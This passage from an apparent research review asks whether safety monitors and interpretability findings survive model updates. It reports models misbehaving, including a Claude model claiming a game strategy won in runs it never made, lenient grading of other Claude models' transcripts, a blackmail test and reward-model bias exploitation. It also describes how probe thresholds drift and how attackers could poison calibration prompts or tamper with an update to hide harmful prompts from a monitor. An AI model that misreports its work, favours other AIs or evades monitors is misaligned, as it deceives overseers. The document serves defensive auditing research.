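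The first nine of the 18 tests started from base models, and most compared a base model with its chat version. Eight of these nine thresholds failed closed. The other nine tests covered new releases of chat models and separate stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Two of their thresholds failed closed, including the one in the group's only test that started from a base model, and one failed open. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference between the groups to the type of update, because the groups also differed in input format.

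Replacing the base model Mistral-7B with its chat version caused the largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The share of harmful prompts flagged also rose, from 40% to 79%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. Replacing that chat model with its next version nearly eliminated false alarms, but detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. This second failure is more dangerous because an operator who saw fewer false alarms might think the monitor had improved. None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

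Two numbers explain most of these changes: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the harmless prompts' scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-alarm rate is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 2.33$, the false-alarm rate is 1%. If an update moves the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate rises to 10%. Shire and Kim tested this idea by shifting and rescaling the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, as they had predicted. Among the 22 cases where the rate had clearly changed, the adjustment met that standard in 77%, compared with 41% when they adjusted the mean alone.

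The same formula gives a check that needs no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model, estimated the new rate and raised an alarm if it had doubled or halved. Across many layers, the check caught 92% of the damaged thresholds and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2% of the damaged thresholds. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold worked about as well as the formula, so an auditor can use the count instead.

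What matters is how far the harmless prompts move along the probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on each of two safety datasets. At the most affected layer, the false-alarm rate reached 1.6 times its target after general training, and 21 and 34 times after safety training. Some test prompts also appeared in the dataset behind the higher figure, so the other one gives the cleaner comparison. At the layer they had selected for the probe, the average harmless prompt moved by 28.9 units after general training and by 51.2 after training on this cleaner safety dataset. Multiplying by the cosine with the probe's direction gives the part that affects the score:

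$$28.9 \times (-0.0013) \approx -0.04, \qquad 51.2 \times 0.0408 \approx 2.1.$$

Both movements were almost perpendicular to the probe, but the small part along it was about 50 times as large after safety training. Safety training may have moved harmless prompts towards the "harmful" side, though this comparison uses one training run per dataset.

### Repairing a stale monitor

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. The operator runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold so that ten of them reach it. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. A new threshold doesn't help if the monitor has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. In Mistral-7B's chat version, the monitor detected 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

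The stored prompts also have to be secure. If an attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very high, the new threshold ends up above the scores of all the harmless ones. With that threshold, the monitor flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim say that *The base case*, an anonymous paper made public in October 2026, reports that the prompts must also come from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

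If an update has worsened a probe's ranking, mapping the new activations back towards the old ones can help. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions, fitted a map $A$ from the new activations $h$ to the old ones, and gave the frozen probe $Ah$ instead of $h$. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered only half of its lost AUC, but the actual recovery was nearly complete. The repaired personal-data probes, for example, had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

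Such a map doesn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted maps for 27 updates, including nine of their own fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with an unrestricted linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. An auditor who maps the activations back should therefore also set a new threshold.

A close fit also does not guarantee a working probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between models using unlabelled neutral text. Flexible maps matched the two models' activations on this text better than rotations did, but probes moved with them transferred less well. The best results came from very simple probes that use the difference between the average activations of the two classes. *Fighting the drift*, another anonymous paper from October 2026, is also less favourable than Duan.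 According to Shire and Kim, it finds that mapping closes much of the gap between a frozen probe and a retrained one, but can also make the frozen probe worse.

Checks on harmless prompts can miss deliberate tampering. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompts from the monitor. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUC rule or the false-alarm check. Testing the monitor on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three cases. However, Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the attack's results, and they did not simulate an attacker trying to evade it.

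Retraining the probe takes more work than reusing it but may improve it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes to distinguish true from false statements on successive versions of OLMo-3. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions than on the base model, at every number of labelled examples tested. A frozen probe may therefore perform as well as before but worse than a new one would.

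### Describing activations by their angles

Another approach avoids fitting a map for each new model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For a prompt $x$ and anchors $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the encoding is

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}.$$

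Suppose a prompt has the activation (1, 0) and two anchors have the activations (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 45° and 90°. If a second model's activations are the same but rotated by 90°, the three vectors become (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles don't change, so a probe trained on them would work equally well in both models. Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so using angles makes their activations comparable but doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. The models can also differ in width, because the encoding has one number for each anchor. Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between the models.

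They trained probes on some models and applied them to others without any labels from the new model. They report how much of the AUC above chance, which is 0.5, each probe kept. For example, probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of 0.818 on their own model and 0.780 on others, and so kept

$$\frac{0.780-0.5}{0.818-0.5} \approx 88\%.$$

The figure was 85% for detecting unsafe responses and 91% for predicting the correct answers to trivia questions. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth.

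Some transferred probes performed near chance. The mathematics probe reached an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. On Llama-3.2-3B, transferred probes also performed near chance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even though a probe trained on that model worked well. Without labels from the new model, an auditor couldn't tell which transfers had failed.

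To test updates to the same model, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. The angle-based probes lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. But angles remove only the effect of rotations. If an update adds (3, 0) to every activation in the first model above, the prompt moves to (4, 0) and the anchors to (4, 1) and (3, 1). The angles fall from 45° and 90° to 14° and 18°. The angle-based probes might therefore still need new thresholds. The study's AUC results don't test this because AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

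### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B in 2024, then replaced a layer's activations in the chat version with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The chat model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% when the autoencoder was trained on the chat model itself. But for the original Gemma 2B, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

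Features can change roles even when an autoencoder still reconstructs activations well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. According to Tsatsos, the base models' autoencoders reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8% worse than base activations. Many features also fired in different contexts. Galichin and colleagues found that some base-model features had begun to respond to harmful instructions in chat models, and their interventions confirmed that these features help produce refusals. An auditor can therefore often keep the old autoencoder but needs to recheck what its features respond to.

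Steering vectors can transfer too. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues took the direction that controls refusal in a chat model and used it to cause and prevent refusals in a base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. But in LLaMA 1 7B, chat training appeared to add new or different mechanisms. LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, so the model can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers during pretraining.

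This experiment moved a vector from the newer model to the older one, as did Kassem and colleagues when they added misalignment directions to base models. An auditor would usually need to move one from the older model to the newer. Both results still suggest that common ancestry makes the transfer possible, since vectors moved between separately trained Pythia models mostly disrupted them. Tsatsos cites similar evidence from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, where directions that exposed one agent worked on others built from the same base model but not on those built from a different one.

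### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different updates and different measures.

| Update | Ranking | False alarms at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Big drops in at most 3.3% of Duan's tests | No figures |
| Base model to chat model | AUC changes of −0.006 to +0.053 | 1.6 to 17 times as many |
| Base model to distilled model | AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.042 | 38 to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29 to 42% |
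| Preference tuning or RL after SFT | AUC changes below 0.001 | 0.8 to 1.1 times as many |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Big drops in 43% of Duan's tests, none in Shire and Kim's average results | 1.6 to 34 times the target after 25 steps, at the worst layer |

Several studies find the largest change between the base model and the first fine-tuned version. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes that detect whether an Olmo model recognizes a test had nearly identical directions in all the post-trained versions, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. In OLMo-2-7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. According to Shire and Kim, both anonymous papers from October 2026 also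 fit this pattern. The first stage of post-training is therefore likely to disturb a probe most. Even so, *The base case* found, according to its full title, that probes trained on base models withstand post-training and fine-tuning best, so this disturbance isn't a reason to avoid training them there.

The results for LoRA remain hard to reconcile. In Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the median AUC loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Fragile personal-data probes explain only part of this difference, because almost a third of Duan's other probes also had big drops after fine-tuning. Duan counted results from six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim chose the layer where the probe worked best before the update. In their tests of public updates, Shire and Kim saw AUC losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. The studies also used different models, data and training settings,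 and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

Which tokens the probe reads may also matter. Duan used the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over its tokens. *Represented but misread* found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well between base and post-trained models when the probes read the text itself. Average separation fell by at most 0.15 at any depth, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 to about 0.90. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model often worked worse than those trained on the base model. When Shire and Kim repeated some tests using only the last position, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat models made the threshold fail open instead of closed. However, this version of the test could also use a different layer.

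The overall size of a change to a model poorly predicts how much it will degrade a monitoring tool. In Tsatsos's study, the angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUC, and in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes, thresholds were further off after 25 steps than after 100 or 400. The base models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had a CKA similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the update roughly tripled the false-alarm rate. A high similarity score therefore can't replace running stored prompts through the new model.

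## Which findings can an auditor reuse on the next version?

After fine-tuning, an auditor can often reuse a finding about a component once a quick test confirms that it still holds. After a new pretraining run, the old head numbers and probe weights are useless, and the auditor can reuse only the hypothesis and the test that supported it. How broadly a finding applies to later versions also depends on exactly what it claims.

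### Six kinds of claim

An update can make "head 5 in layer 20 copies names" false while the weaker claim "some head copies names" stays true. The table gives the most likely way for each kind of claim to become false. No study has tracked all six kinds of claim through all three kinds of update, so the entries are extrapolated from separate studies.

| Claim | After a light fine-tune | After heavy post-training | After a new pretraining run | Test that renews it |
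|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named component does X | The model may use it more, less or in new contexts | Other components may share or take over the role | The label means nothing | Ablate it and measure its direct effect |
| Some component does X | Rarely breaks | Several components may now share the role | Usually holds for simple roles, doubtful for complex ones | Search every layer with the original score, then ablate |
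| The model uses algorithm A | Rarely breaks, though other parts may now help | Training may add steps | Another algorithm may work as well | Check the errors that A predicts; run the old circuit if labels persist |
| A direction encodes property P | Scores shift, and the direction may turn | Both are more likely | The coordinates no longer match | Score labelled examples, then steer |
| A feature's label is correct | The feature may fire on different text | Later layers may also use it differently | The old dictionary doesn't apply | Reread its strongest examples, then steer |
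| A mechanism is absent | A little training may activate it | Training may create it | The old search is no evidence | Search again with a method that finds a planted example |

Findings of absence are the hardest to reuse, because they depend on a search that would have found the mechanism, whereas one example can establish that a mechanism exists. Even light fine-tuning can undermine such a finding. In Llama, fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary examples made existing heads follow hints in chat format. A behaviour can also reappear after earlier versions did not clearly show it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that another Claude had written them. The bias was only 0.1 points out of 10, but Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show it clearly. An auditor who had tested a model released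 between these two might have dropped the check too soon.

Claims that some part of a model plays a certain role can survive much larger changes. Earlier research found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes before it writes the line. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for the same planning in the later Claude Opus 4.6. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

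At the end of a couplet's first line, the NLA's description of Opus's activation already included "rabbit", the word Opus later used as its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's activation. When they added it strongly enough, this worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The researchers reused the prompt and the hypothesis from Haiku, but they needed a new instrument and a new causal test.

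### One head and one probe through three updates

As an invented example, suppose an audit concludes that a head and a probe detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The model mentions a test in 40% of test transcripts, and ablating head 5 in layer 20 lowers this to 15%. The probe reads layer 24 and flags 90% of test transcripts and 1% of ordinary ones.

The probe might only be responding to the format of benchmark questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem with NLA descriptions, because nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested. They therefore varied conditions that should change this belief, by comparing tests with real use, rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. The descriptions mostly changed as expected, though some differences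 were within the noise.

An auditor can run the same checks on the probe, but none is decisive alone. Rewriting a benchmark question to look realistic also removes the benchmark format, so a change in the probe's score could come from the format. Adding a steering vector $v$ to the activation changes a linear probe's score by $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, regardless of what the model represents. Real users' questions that happen to look like exam questions would be a useful extra control.

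The developer then briefly fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations. The head keeps its label, so the auditor repeats the ablation. Mentions of a test fall from 38% to 14%, so the finding about the head still holds. But the probe now flags 4% of ordinary transcripts. The auditor raises the threshold until it flags 1% again, then confirms that it still catches 87% of test transcripts.

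After a long round of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model mentions a test in only 4% of test transcripts, and ablating the head lowers this to 3%. The head may have lost its role, or the model may have learned not to mention tests, in which case ablation could barely lower the rate even if the head kept its role. How often models say they suspect a test does vary between versions. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more verbalized evaluation awareness than in earlier models, while in the card for Mythos 5, it notes that the model doesn't always verbalize this awareness.

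The auditor therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the model's written output, such as a probe's score. The old probe's AUC has fallen to 0.80, but a new probe on the same layer reaches 0.96, so the layer still encodes the information, but in a different direction. If ablating the head substantially lowers the new probe's scores on test transcripts, the head still contributes to evaluation awareness.

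Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch. Head 5 in layer 20 is now an unrelated component, and the old probe may not have the right number of weights. The auditor keeps the prompts, the labelled transcripts and the tests, and searches every head for the old effect. If the model has 80 layers of 64 heads, and each head has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 256 of the 5,120 heads will pass even if none detects when the model is being tested. Retesting those heads on new prompts at the same standard would still leave about 13, so the second round has to be stricter. If no single head passes, several may share the role, and a new probe can still show whether the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

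### Checks in order of cost

1. **Rerun the causal test.** With 200 stored prompts, testing one head takes 400 runs, half of them with the head ablated. This works for a named component only if the new version inherited the old weights.
2. **Recalibrate the threshold.** This needs only stored ordinary prompts. If ten of 1,000 prompts exceed a threshold, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a precise target needs more prompts.
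3. **Refit the probe.** This requires labelled examples. If the probe reads responses, they should come from the new version, which may write differently. A new probe that does much better than the old one suggests that the direction has turned. If both do badly, the information may be in another layer, in a form that a linear probe can't read, or gone.
4. **Repeat the discovery.** Researchers train a new sparse autoencoder, crosscoder or NLA and interpret the results afresh. On artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learn the features exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. Cutting the training short to save money could therefore miss what is new.

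Rerunning, recalibrating and refitting test only for mechanisms the auditor already knows about, so a new version could pass all these checks and still have learned something dangerous. An auditor should therefore search for mechanisms again after heavy post-training or a new pretraining run, even if the new version passes. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing internals might have caught the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release, though this is hypothetical.

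The original auditor can make each finding easier to recheck by recording a pass mark with it. For example, the pass mark might be that ablating the head must lower the rate at which the model mentions a test by at least ten percentage points on a stored set of prompts. The next auditor then can't relax the standard after seeing the result. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

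### When an old signal disappears

If the old probe stops flagging test transcripts, the model may have stopped recognizing tests, or the probe may have stopped working. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial estimate that the new version still recognizes tests, $s$ the chance that a working probe would detect this, and $r$ the chance that the probe still works after the update. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that the model recognizes tests even though the probe is silent is

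$$\frac{p\,(1-rs)}{p\,(1-rs) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$, a negative result from a probe that certainly works lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If the probe has only an even chance of still working, a negative result lowers it only to 35%.

A tool built for the right model can also miss a signal. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being in a test more often than the NLA detected evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had applied the NLA to only 50 random tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If 20 of 4,000 tokens carry the signal, a sample of 50 includes at least one of them only about 22% of the time. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because the NLA didn't detect awareness even at tokens next to the model's own statement.

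An auditor who moves to another layer between versions could also miss a signal that the model still has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An NLA just before the middle of the network produced text about reward-model bias. NLAs two thirds of the way through often produced text about particular biases but not about the idea that connected them.

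If the tool detects nothing in the new version, the auditor should check that it works on known examples of the behaviour from that version before concluding that the behaviour is absent. For evaluation awareness, these could be transcripts in which the new version's output states that it is being tested. This check is a minimum standard, since a tool that passes might still miss awareness that never appears in the model's output.

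### What developers rebuild and what they carry over

According to its publications, Anthropic builds new instruments for new models but reuses its procedures. These publications don't show what other developers do. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit used model diffing to track how evaluation-aware behaviour emerged during training.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), attribution graphs (estimates of how features contribute to an output) and sparse autoencoder features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers can use such features for monitoring by finding one that is active in a worrying transcript and using it as a probe on other transcripts. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the audit also found that inhibiting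 representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. This causal evidence is more useful than a count of how often the representation appears.

NLAs don't carry over directly, because both of an NLA's language models start as copies of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained separate NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but used the same training data each time and read each model at about two thirds of its depth. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview read a snapshot from post-training at a similar depth. Using the same relative depth makes comparisons easier, but an auditor could repeatedly miss anything visible only earlier in the network.

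The audit of Mythos 5.1 reused a procedure from the Opus 5 audit. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from its output. In one coding session, the model wrote that one version of a game strategy had won in its runs, but the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model's internal state encoded the fact that it had never run the game.

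Anthropic took all the activations for this analysis from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, although most of the card's other evaluations used the final version. The white-box section doesn't report a repeat on the final version, so applying its results to the released model means assuming that they still hold after the rest of training. This is plausible, since later stages of post-training usually affect monitors less than the first. Repeating the analysis on a few transcripts from the final version would test the assumption directly.

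*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a high score for evaluation awareness, meaning that a judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 comprised about 720 investigations. If the figures for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each come from a similar number of transcripts, the rise from 36% to 43% would be about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

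Better tools could still explain part of the rise, since a new NLA that describes evaluation awareness more clearly could raise the score even if the model hasn't changed. Testing each version's tools on transcripts with a known answer would help rule this out. In a post, cheema objects that the card contains little about how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount its reassuring results.

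Developers also carry over conclusions from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published a month later, keeps the report's overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Experience with earlier models is reasonable evidence about a close successor but weaker evidence about a much larger model, and the report lists the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale as a limitation.

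### Does an audit need findings that generalise?

Trott argues that even if software can analyse each new model automatically, researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble and differ from each other, if only to make sense of so many separate results. More practically, auditors need to know how much repeated analyses of one unchanged model differ before they conclude that an update changed anything.

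Automated investigators also depend on expectations about where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why the model that exploited reward-model biases was misaligned. The relevant documents were in its pretraining data. Agents that could search only this data did better than agents that could also search the fine-tuning data, apparently because the agents with access to both expected the cause to be in fine-tuning and mainly searched there. Automation is a good reason to repeat the discovery more often, but reliable expectations are still needed.

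A single product can involve several models. This weakens another objection, which is that an audit concerns one model, so it doesn't matter whether others share its mechanisms. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so findings about the internals of one apply to the other. But when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can take over the conversation. Anthropic tested this arrangement with Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, and a probe built on Fable 5.1 might not work on either. Trott accepts that generalisation would be irrelevant if interpretability aimed only to describe individual models, but he thinks most of the field wants general claims. Auditors only need to know what carries over between the models they are responsible for, even if nothing is universal.

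In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability works at the wrong level. They see large neural networks as complex systems that researchers can't usefully explain through small parts, and they would start from high-level representations instead. The evidence partly supports their view when an auditor is choosing which findings to reuse, since few neurons have close counterparts in another seed and the residual stream seems to agree better across seeds than individual heads do. But probes and steering vectors, which work at a higher level than single components, also need retesting after an update.

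High-level descriptions can also lose detail. *Circuits Updates* describes an experiment that averaged a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training a sparse autoencoder on them. A language model judged the resulting features a more complete description of the turn than ordinary features 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with these features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model recognizes when it is being tested can start with high-level representations. The auditor still has to study the components to find out which ones produce that recognition and whether disabling them would change the model's behaviour.
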